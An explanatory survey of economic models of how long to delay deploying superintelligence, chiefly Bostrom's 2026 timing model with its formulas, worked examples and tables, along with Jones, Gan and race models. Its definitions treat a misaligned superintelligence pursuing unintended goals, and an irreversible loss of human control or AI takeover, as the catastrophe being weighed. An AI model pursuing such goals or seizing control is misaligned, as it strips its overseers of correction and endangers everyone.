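# Economic models of the optimal length of delay before advanced AI

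## The question the models ask and the terms they use

Economic models of delay before advanced AI estimate how long, if at all, the world should wait before deploying superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, which lowers the chance that deploying it ends in disaster. But during the delay, people go on dying of diseases that such an AI might have cured, the economy grows more slowly than it could have, and the world stays exposed to war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. The best delay is the one at which the harm from waiting slightly longer would equal the benefit.

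In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. A more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but a heart attack may come first. Bostrom uses this analogy in place of the more common one with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, so declining to build superintelligence is not safe for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how risky superintelligence is and how quickly it is becoming safer to build.

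### Whether to launch, when to launch, how long to run

Arguments about slowing AI often run together three questions whose answers do not even come in the same units.

Whether to launch at all depends on a cut-off, the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching. Bostrom supposes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 percent.

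The 97 percent cut-off is of little use in deciding how long to wait, and it is not a reason to hurry. It compares launching with never launching, but the usual alternative to launching today is launching later. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and would be 45 percent next year. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life, compared with 40 if AI is never launched. Waiting a year gives about 750, even after allowing for the people who die in the meantime.

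In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long to run an AI whose danger comes with use. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries, say, a 1 percent chance of ending humanity for each year it runs. Under one set of assumptions, the best choice is to run it for 40 years and then switch it off. A long period in Jones's results therefore reflects a willingness to take risks, whereas a long delay in Bostrom's reflects caution. Jones mentions the option of holding the AI back until the risk can be lowered, but leaves it out of the calculation.

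### Probabilities and hazards

Here, launch means the large-scale deployment of superintelligent AI, and delay means the time from when launch becomes possible (or from a model's start date) until launch. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that launch kills everyone or permanently ends human control, and p0 is its value if launch happened now. If p0 is 10 percent, launching now has a 90 percent chance of going well.

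One of the two disasters in that definition can happen without the other. Bostrom's calculations concern extinction, and he points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might leave some people alive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats an irreversible loss of human control as the disaster. Gan's main scenario uses a probability of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan also cites 25 percent from the forecasting team Samotsvety, for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures do not cover quite the same event or period. All of them are judgments, so a calculation that starts from one shows only what follows if that judgment is right.

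The rate of safety progress, r, is the continuous rate at which the probability of catastrophe falls while launch is delayed. If the probability falls by 10 percent of its value each year, a 10 percent risk becomes 9 percent after one year and 5.9 percent after five. The formula is p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the probability with no delay and t is the delay in years. In this example, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

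A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but the probability that the event has happened grows a little more slowly, because the event can happen only once. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability that the event has happened by then is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent.

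Three hazards recur in the models:

- Background mortality before launch, m0, is the yearly death hazard of a living person. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to match an average of 40 remaining years.
- Mortality after a successful launch, m1, is 1/1,400 in the same model, or about 0.07 percent a year. That is roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.
- The background extinction hazard, b, is the yearly chance that something other than the AI launch destroys humanity's future. If b were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a disaster within a century would be about 9.5 percent.

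It also matters whether a danger grows with time. State risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in some condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the term to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the risk is 5.8 percent over six months and 11 percent over a year. Step risk comes from making an advance, however quickly it is made. If a launch has a 10 percent step risk, that risk is the same after six months of preparation as after a year, unless somebody uses the extra time to reduce it.

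In the simplest models of delay, launching the AI is the step risk, and ordinary death or some other global disaster is the state risk that accumulates beforehand. Gan finds both kinds within AI development. A model poses a state risk for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one poses a step risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Developing at half speed doubles the time spent at each level of capability, which doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, before accounting for what safety researchers learn in the extra time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a related argument against earlier work that assumed stagnation was perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, further progress can lower total risk, either by bringing protective technologies sooner or by making society rich enough to pay for more safety.

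### One year's wait, worked through

Suppose launching today has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of reaching the good outcome. If the launch is delayed a year, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, and so a 97.5 percent chance of living to see it.

If safety work has cut the risk to 8 percent by the end of the delay, the chance of reaching the good outcome is 0.975 × 0.92, or 89.7 percent, slightly below the 90 percent chance without a delay. If the risk has fallen to 7 percent, the chance is 0.975 × 0.93, or 90.7 percent, and the delay was worth it. The break-even point is a risk of about 7.7 percent.

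The general rule is to wait while the next year's fall in risk is worth more than what the year costs. Here the cost is the chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the chance that the later launch would have gone well:

p(now) − p(next year) > h × (1 − p(next year))

where h is the chance of dying in the year. A fall from 10 to 8 percent is 2 points against a cost of 2.3, so it fails. A fall to 7 is 3 points against a cost of 2.3, so it passes.

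Under this test, the same rate of safety progress can justify waiting at one level of risk but not at another. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers a launch risk of 10 percent by only one point, which is too little to justify the wait. It lowers a launch risk of 50 percent by five points, which exceeds the loss from waiting of about 1.4 points. That loss is also smaller at the higher risk, because a person who dies during the wait misses a launch that had only a 55 percent chance of going well.

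The rule covers only the next year, so it can give the wrong answer when progress comes in bursts. If the risk stays at 10 percent for the first year and drops to 3 percent in the second, the first year of waiting fails the test on its own. But waiting both years gives a 92.2 percent chance of the good outcome, compared with 90 percent for launching at once.

The 2.5 percent figure is also questionable. It assumes that deaths are spread evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, whereas real deaths are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the people now alive. At that rate, the risk would need to fall only to about 9.3 percent for a one-year wait to be worthwhile. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the correction matters most for short delays.

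### Time, risk and whose interests count

The example compares two chances of reaching the same prize. It leaves out when the prize arrives, how people feel about risk, and who is meant to receive it.

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which benefits count for less solely because they come later. At 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life today. Bostrom's rate excludes the risk of dying before a benefit arrives, because the mortality hazard already accounts for it.

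Risk aversion, γ, measures how sharply the value of extra consumption or extra life falls as a person has more. Jones applies it to consumption. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Bostrom applies it to length of life, and remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. With γ at 0.26, a value he takes from health economics, the standard formula implies that the bet is worth taking only if the chance of heads is above about 60 percent. Because the two scales measure different things, we can't infer from a γ of 2 over consumption how someone would bet with years of life.

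Changing whose interests count can be enough to reverse the conclusion about whether to wait. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, and what matters most is whether humanity survives. Suppose waiting one year would lower the launch risk from 10 to 9 percent. For a living person with a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, waiting lowers the chance of being alive after the launch from 90 to 88.7 percent. For humanity, with a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct from other causes during the year, waiting raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.9 percent. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be best on the impersonal view if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive.

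### Who built the models

Lifespan models, of which Bostrom's from 2026 is the main one, calculate the launch date that gives living people the most expected years of life, adjusted for quality and impatience. Growth models weigh higher consumption against the risk of extinction. Jones built the best known in 2023, drawing on his earlier work on growth and the value of life, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model belongs to the same line of work. Models of humanity's survival leave out income and individual lifespans and maximise only the chance of a good long-run future. D. Binder built one in 2021, which Bostrom describes as a minimalist model of timing.

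Learning models assume that society does not yet know how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) found that society should adopt such a technology gradually while it learns about the risks. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* generally favours faster adoption, assuming that regulators discover harms by watching the technology in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model.

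In 2026, Gan developed models of regulation under a deadline to examine whether a regulator can cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and also promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late. The answer depends on how much a given amount of safety research lowers later risk. This quantity, called safety productivity, has never been measured. According to Gan, the condition for an extra month of delay to be worthwhile is the one Binder and Bostrom use, with safety productivity added as an unknown.

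Most models of delay treat launch as a single event on one date. Bostrom grants that launch may in reality be a long series of advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to still apply. Gan instead models a development period that lasts 18 months at full speed, with some danger throughout.

Most of the models also assume a single decision-maker, though Bostrom stresses that nobody has full control over the date. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator must restrain a firm that may not bear the full harm it causes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two rival countries, each of which might secretly break a pause. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that when the number of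 firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though each can expect to lose by reaching AGI.

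## Lives lost while waiting and the speed of safety progress

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and only then lets the date vary. A person can expect 1/m0 more years of life without superintelligence and 1/m1 after a successful launch, so launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − p)/m1 > 1/m0, which is the same as p < 1 − m1/m0

The cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. The 40 is the rounded difference in years between life expectancy at birth worldwide, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 is the life expectancy in years if the death rate of healthy young adults, 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, never rose with age.

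The cut-off depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If people instead gained only 20 years, living 60 more rather than 40, Bostrom calculates that the cut-off would drop to 33 percent. Quality of life matters a great deal in this case. The cut-off would rise to 67 percent if life after launch were twice as good as life now, and to 93 percent if it were ten times as good. When people can expect to live 1,400 years, the same improvements raise the cut-off only from 97.1 percent to 98.6 and 99.7 percent.

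These figures are averages, and nobody would actually live for the average time. At a risk of 96 percent, launching now gives an average of 56 more years, which is more than 40. But that average combines a 96 percent chance that everyone dies immediately with a 4 percent chance that people live for about another 1,400 years.

### The objection to 97 percent

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper drew an awkward consequence from a footnote that lets p stand for either the chance that launch kills everyone or the expected share of humanity it kills. Under the second reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain and letting the rest live for centuries is equivalent to a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for centuries. The commenter expects nearly everyone to find the certain killing horrible. Anyone who cares even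 a little about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the 3 percent who survive the certain killing could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, and isn't meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. The model ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people, and it values a person's thousandth year as much as their fortieth. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes matched on every measure. Such a lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, even if their chances had been equal.

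That answers the charge that Bostrom endorses a 97 percent risk. It doesn't fully answer the commenter, who pointed out that the same problem arises in the timing model at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens at a risk of 32 percent. Ranking dates by average years of life means treating a 32 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 32 percent of people. Someone who would refuse to kill a third of humanity to lengthen other people's lives therefore has reason to want the calculation to include more than life expectancy. The objection doesn't settle how much longer they should want to wait.

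### The heart patient and the daily deaths

The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can expect to live for several more months without the operation. The decision depends on the chance of finding a better surgeon, the patient's attitude to risk, how much the patient values distant years, and how much better life would be after the operation. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the decision about AI.

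The analogy shows why refusing to act isn't safe, but it exaggerates the urgency. A patient with an average of six months left has about an 86 percent chance of dying within a year, so waiting a year for a better surgeon would usually be fatal. The average living person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that time, according to Bostrom's figures. Humanity is more like a patient who will probably live for decades without surgery and whose surgeon is still in training.

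Patients also consent to surgery, and the mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would dismiss the question rather than name 95, 20 or even 1 percent. A forum commenter similarly complained that the analogy gives the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom answered that the patient does normally decide, but that working out the trade-offs can still inform the choice, whoever ought to make it.

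The figure of 170,000 deaths a day also makes the argument urgent, but it has to be compared with the lives that a day of safety progress would save. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. One day's delay then lowers it by about 0.014 percentage points, which saves about 1.2 million lives in expectation in a population of 8.2 billion. Of the 170,000 people who die during that day, half would have died anyway in a failed launch, so the delay leads to about 85,000 extra deaths. If the risk were only 1 percent, the same proportional progress would save about 24,000 lives a day and the delay would lead to about 168,000 extra deaths. The daily death toll is therefore a strong reason to hurry when the risk is already low or is hardly falling, and a weak one otherwise.

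### Deriving the best date

The timing model puts this comparison into a formula. Bostrom holds both death hazards constant and assumes that the catastrophe probability falls from p0 at the continuous rate r, so after a delay of t years it is p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt).

A person alive today is still alive after t years with probability e^(−m0 t). Adding up these probabilities from now until launch gives the expected years of life during the wait:

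(1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0

For a ten-year wait with m0 at 0.025, this comes to 8.8 years, because some people die before the ten years are up.

Those who survive the wait then face the launch. It goes well with probability 1 − p0 e^(−rt), and if it does, they can expect another 1/m1 years. Multiplying the three parts together and adding the years before launch gives the total:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

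The now-or-never choice is between the two extremes of this formula. E is (1 − p0) × 1,400 with no delay and 40 with an endless delay.

The best delay is the point at which waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Differentiating with respect to t, setting the result to zero and dividing by e^(−m0 t), which appears in every term, gives

1 + r × p(t)/m1 − m0 × (1 − p(t))/m1 = 0

Each term is the effect of waiting at the rate of one more year. The 1 is the year of ordinary life that people live in the meantime. The next term is the gain from a safer launch: the risk falls by r × p(t), and each point of risk is worth a hundredth of 1,400 years. The last term is the loss. A fraction m0 of people die during the year, and they miss a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − p(t). Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p(t) gives the level of risk at which to launch,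 p*:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

It is best to wait while the risk is above p* and to launch once it has fallen that far. To find how long that takes, set p0 e^(−rt) equal to p* and take logarithms:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the risk is already below p*, the expression in square brackets is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the best delay is zero.

If the hazards and the rate of progress stay the same, p* stays fixed and the risk keeps falling towards it, so a recommended wait of three years shrinks to two after one year. This answers a commenter who asked whether such a rule would ever lead to a launch if the average person always has 40 years left. The recommended wait would stay at three years if the risk stopped falling.

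If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then r is 0.105 and p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to p*, and at the model's death rate, 21 percent of the people now alive die in that time. Launching at that point gives an average of about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

The table applies the formula to other cases, with delays in years.

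| Annual fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 31.8% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

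Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, which is a slip that a forum commenter caught by recomputing it.

None of these delays has to be timed precisely. In the example with a best delay of 9.4 years, waiting either five or 15 years gives an average of about 875 years of life, within 4 percent of the best result. But a 30-year wait gives only about 670 years, slightly less than launching at once. Bostrom recommends against fixating on the specific numbers.

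### Why slow and fast progress both favour an early launch

For an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is zero at the slowest rate of safety progress in the table, peaks at about 9.6 years when the risk falls by roughly 7.5 percent a year, and drops to less than two years at the fastest rate.

When safety progress is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a starting risk of 50 percent drops by only half a point in the first year. Over the same year about 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have survived a launch, which is a loss of about 1.25 points. Later years are worse, because there is less risk left to remove and those who die give up a better chance of surviving a launch. The best choice is therefore to launch at once, at a risk of 50 percent. The difficulty of making AI safe, which people who favour a long pause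 often cite, can affect the wait in either direction in this model. A high starting risk lengthens it, but slow progress can remove the case for waiting altogether.

When safety progress is fast, the optimal delay is short. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 percent to 5 percent in one year and to 1 percent in about 20 months, after which further waiting gains almost nothing. The optimal delay is also short when progress is slow, but the launch then goes ahead at nearly the full original risk.

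The formula also gives the slowest rate of safety progress that justifies any delay. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the risk must fall by at least 2.3 percent a year. The minimum rises to about 9 percent a year for an initial risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent a year for a risk of 10 percent, and about 37 percent a year for a risk of 5 percent. At an initial risk of 1 percent, progress would have to remove about 91 percent of the risk each year to justify even a short wait. Under this model, someone who thinks the risk is already small has little reason to wait, almost regardless of how fast safety research is progressing.

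Disagreement about the initial risk can change the optimal delay less than one might expect. Suppose one person puts the risk at 50 percent and another at 99 percent, and both think it falls by 10 percent a year. Both should launch when it reaches 18.6 percent, so the first should wait 9.4 years and the second 15.9, a difference of six and a half years. If both think the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first should launch today and the second should wait 35.5 years.

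Never launching is best only if the risk exceeds 97.1 percent and will not fall. With no progress, r is zero and p* becomes 1 − m1/m0, the same cut-off as in the now-or-never choice. Any steady proportional progress, however slow, rules out "never" because the risk eventually drops below p*, though this can take most of a lifetime. At an initial risk of 99 percent and an annual fall of 0.1 percent, the best delay is 58 years. More than three quarters of the people now alive would be dead by then, and the launch would still have a 93 percent chance of killing the rest. This delay gives an average of 52 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching, only because life expectancy after a successful launch is so long, at 1,400 years.

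### How much the medical assumptions matter

The model assumes that a successful launch cures ageing immediately and that people would otherwise keep dying at today's rates. There is no direct evidence for the cure. Bostrom cites arguments about what should be possible from a book on nanomedicine, his own *Superintelligence* and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Still, the premise is not very controversial among people who take superintelligence seriously. Haggstrom, who finds the paper's conclusions reckless, agrees that the prospects for radically longer lives would be excellent if the AI were aligned.

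The assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life matters a great deal if it is completely wrong. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, but it would be about 19.5 years if a successful launch gave people only 60 more years. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the same change moves the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 74 years. The delays are longer because the gain is only an extra 20 years, so it makes sense for people to live most of an ordinary life before taking the risk.

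The best delay depends much less on how long people would live after launch. It is 11.2 years if they would live another 200 years, and 9.1 if there is no limit. One commenter objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom conceded that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said it was an illustration. But the objection does not hold in the timing model, because a longer life after launch raises the value of a safer launch and the loss from dying before launch in the same proportion. As m1 shrinks towards zero, p* approaches m0/(m0 + r) and goes no higher. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that ceiling is 19 percent, so it is worth waiting for a 50 percent risk to fall even if life after launch has no limit.

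For the same reason, the cure doesn't have to be certain. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. The average remaining lifespan after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the best delay rises from 9.4 to about 11.5 years. The result is the same if the cure is certain but only one person in ten receives it, as long as the calculation looks only at averages. A commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. In that case the argument fails, because the average gain is a few hours, which wouldn't justify a risk above about one in 80,000. The case for an early launch therefore depends on the cure reaching a reasonable share of humanity, which is partly a political assumption.

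Bostrom writes that superintelligence would make the cures imminent, and in the model the death rate drops on the day of launch. He is more cautious about medical breakthroughs from AI systems just short of superintelligence, saying that clinical trials and the time it takes to supply the whole world make a quick fall in death rates unlikely. Some of those obstacles would presumably remain after a launch. A superintelligence might need fewer trials, but it would still have to make the treatments and get them to billions of people.

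A lag of this kind hardly changes the best launch date. If the cures took ten years to arrive, a successful launch would be worth about 1,100 years instead of 1,400, and the best delay would lengthen by about a month. People would die during the lag whatever the launch year, so the lag makes every date worse by almost the same proportion. The lag would matter more if some of the work could be done before launch. If researchers built up trial capacity and factories during the wait, for example, a year's delay in launching would postpone the cures by less than a year, so fewer people would die because of the delay.

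The assumption that only superintelligence can save people drew more criticism. One commenter found it odd that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely ordinary biotechnology is to extend life over the next few decades. Bostrom grants that cures arriving before launch would lengthen the best delay. For instance, if people could expect 80 more years without superintelligence, the delay in the standard example would be about 15 years.

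Others asked about cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Suppose everyone who died during the wait were frozen and a superintelligence could eventually revive half of them. Waiting until almost no risk remained would then give an average of 40 years of ordinary life plus half of 1,400 years, or 740 years, compared with 700 for launching today at a 50 percent risk. Leaving aside whatever else might go wrong over the centuries, waiting would be better even with very slow safety progress, where the plain model favours an immediate launch. Bostrom replied that current methods may well already preserve people adequately, but that almost nobody signs up. As long as so few people do, cryonics can affect what an individual should want but barely changes the average.

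The assumed death rate probably biases the model more than any of this. The model uses a constant 2.5 percent a year, about three times the actual rate at the start of the wait. If the death rate among people now alive instead starts at the actual 0.8 percent and rises by 0.06 points a year, they still live about 40 more years on average, but the best delay in the standard example rises from 9.4 to about 13 years. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about four years. More realistic mortality consistently favours a longer wait, though still one of years rather than generations, because few people die in the early years, when safety work has the most risk to remove.

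### Whether risk falls at a steady rate

So the main uncertainty is in r. Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that safety work removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. The assumption is convenient because it keeps the probability between zero and its starting value and leads to a formula that can be solved on paper. It would also be roughly right if the danger came from many separate flaws of similar importance and each year's research found a fixed share of those that remained.

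Other assumptions about safety progress are just as plausible. If researchers fixed the same number of flaws every year, the risk would fall by the same amount each year. Starting at 50 percent and falling five percentage points a year, it would reach zero after ten years, and the optimal delay in the model would be the full ten years. That is close to the 9.4-year delay when the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, but the risk at launch would be zero instead of 18.6 percent.

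Progress might also slow as researchers used up the easier problems. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year after that, the best delay would be five years, and the system would launch at a risk of about 30 percent. In a later model, Bostrom drops the constant rate of progress, arguing that people tend to solve the easiest problems first and can learn more once they have the finished system to study.

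The curve also assumes that waiting makes the launch safer. That is reasonable if developers hold a particular system back while they test and repair it. It is less clear if they spend the delay building more capable systems, because the AI they eventually launch could be harder to control than the one they postponed. The value of r might then be close to zero or negative. Nobody can tell which case applies without measuring safety productivity.

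There may also be a level below which safety research cannot push the risk. With a floor of f, only the part of the risk above f shrinks, so that p(t) = f + (p0 − f) × e^(−rt). Working through the same steps gives a new launch point:

p* = (m0 − m1 + r × f)/(m0 + r)

A floor raises p*, so the best launch is sooner and riskier. In the standard example, a floor of 10 percent shortens the best delay from 9.4 to 8.3 years and raises the risk at launch from 18.6 to 26.7 percent. With a floor of 30 percent, the best delay is 4.2 years. With a floor of 40 percent, it is zero, because waiting could lower the risk only from 50 percent to 40 at most, and people would be dying in the meantime.

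In Bostrom's model, a risk that nobody can remove justifies never launching advanced AI only if it is above 97 percent. If it is lower, people who launch once the risk has fallen to that floor get more years on average than the 40 they would get by never launching. This runs against the common intuition that a danger nobody can remove is a reason to hold off.

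## Discounting, and why it can lengthen or shorten the delay

The formula so far gives every year of life the same weight, whether a person lives it next year or in the year 3000. Most of the 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring are centuries away, so anyone who cares less about distant years will value the launch much less. Impatience therefore favours a longer delay if superintelligence would only make life longer, but it can favour an earlier launch if superintelligence would also make life much better.

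### Impatience and the chance of dying first

Bostrom's discount rate, ρ, measures only impatience, which economists call pure time preference. It leaves out the risk of dying first, but that risk also reduces the value of future life, so the two rates are added together. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that value falls before launch at the rate m0 + ρ, or 5.5 percent a year, so a year of ordinary life 23 years from now is worth 28 percent as much as a year today. After a successful launch, it falls at m1 + ρ, or about 3.1 percent a year.

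Discounting has a large effect over a whole life. At 3 percent, the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence are worth 1/(m0 + ρ), or 18.2 of today's years, and the 1,400 years they can expect after a successful launch are worth 1/(m1 + ρ), or 32.6. Discounting therefore reduces the value of life after a successful launch from 35 times that of ordinary life to 1.8 times. It also lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97 percent to 44 percent. Even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 of today's years, so at this rate living far longer than 1,400 years adds little value.

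### The discounted formula

To find the best date, replace each mortality hazard in the earlier formula with the sum of that hazard and ρ, and leave the catastrophe probability p(t) as it was. The expected value of launching after t years is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − p(t))/(m1 + ρ)

Differentiate with respect to t, set the result to zero, divide by e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) and multiply by m1 + ρ:

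(m1 + ρ) + r × p(t) − (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p(t)) = 0

The two ρ terms that don't multiply p(t) cancel, which leaves

p(t) × (m0 + ρ + r) = m0 − m1

Substituting p0 × e^(−rt) for p(t) and taking logarithms gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same result, despite a slip in one intermediate line, which has e^(−rt) where it should have e^(rt).

Because ρ appears only in the numerator, a higher discount rate can never shorten the delay in this version of the model. In the standard example, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the risk at which to launch from 18.6 to 15.1 percent and lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. A 5 percent discount rate lengthens it to 12.5 years.

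Discounting changes the best delay far more when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 29 years at a 3 percent discount rate or 56 years at 5 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best delay at a 3 percent rate is 612 years. By then, fewer than 2,000 of today's 8.2 billion people would be alive under the model's constant death rate, and in reality none would be. If safety work instead halves the risk every year from a starting level of 50 percent, the best delay is about 3.9 years with or without a 3 percent discount rate.

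### Adding quality of life

A superintelligence that could cure ageing could presumably improve life in other ways too. Bostrom gives each year before launch a quality weight q0 and each year after a successful launch a weight q1, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. Three abbreviations keep the algebra short:

- A = q0/(m0 + ρ) is the value today of living an ordinary life with no launch.
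- B = m0 + ρ is the rate at which death and impatience together reduce the value of a launch that has yet to happen.
- C = q1/(m1 + ρ) is the value of life after a successful launch, measured from the day of the launch.

The expected value of launching after t years becomes

E(t) = A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − p(t))

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by e^(−Bt) gives

AB − BC(1 − p(t)) + C × r × p(t) = 0

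Solving for p(t) gives the risk at or below which it is best to launch immediately:

p* = B(C − A)/[C(B + r)]

This is easier to interpret as a product:

p* = (1 − A/C) × B/(B + r)

The factor 1 − A/C is the cut-off from the now-or-never choice, and the factor B/(B + r) adjusts it for the option of launching later. In the standard example with no discounting and no gain in quality, the first factor is 97.1 percent and the second is 19.2 percent. Being able to wait while the risk falls therefore lowers the highest risk at which launching is optimal from 97.1 percent to the product of the two factors, 18.6 percent.

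### Why an enormous prize does not justify any risk

The better life after launch would be, the larger C becomes and the closer A/C gets to zero. But p* can never exceed B/(B + r), which is

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this ceiling is 34.3 percent. Someone facing a 50 percent risk should still wait 3.6 years, however good life after launch would be.

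The reason is the same as for a longer life: with a larger prize, people lose more if they die before the launch, and also more if the launch fails. Suppose life after launch would be 10,000 times as good as life now, so that the years lived while waiting hardly count. Launching at a 50 percent risk of failure is worth 50 percent of the prize. Waiting a year raises the chance of success to 55 percent, but the risk of dying and impatience reduce the value of the later launch by about 5.4 percent. Waiting is therefore worth 52 percent of the prize, which is better than launching now. If the risk is already down to 30 percent, launching now is worth 70 percent of the prize and waiting a year is worth only 69 percent, so launching is better. Making the prize a million times as good as life now would change neither answer, because both options offer the same prize.

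The ceiling exists only because waiting reduces the risk. If r, the rate at which the risk falls, is zero, the ceiling rises to 100 percent, and a large enough prize justifies almost any gamble. At a 3 percent discount rate, the ceiling is 85 percent if the risk falls by 1 percent a year and 7 percent if it halves every year. Anyone who defends an immediate launch at a high risk because the future could be so good must therefore argue that safety research is achieving very little. Models of humanity's survival contain a similar ceiling, with the background extinction hazard in place of death and impatience.

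### When impatience speeds up the launch

The table gives the best delay in years for an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
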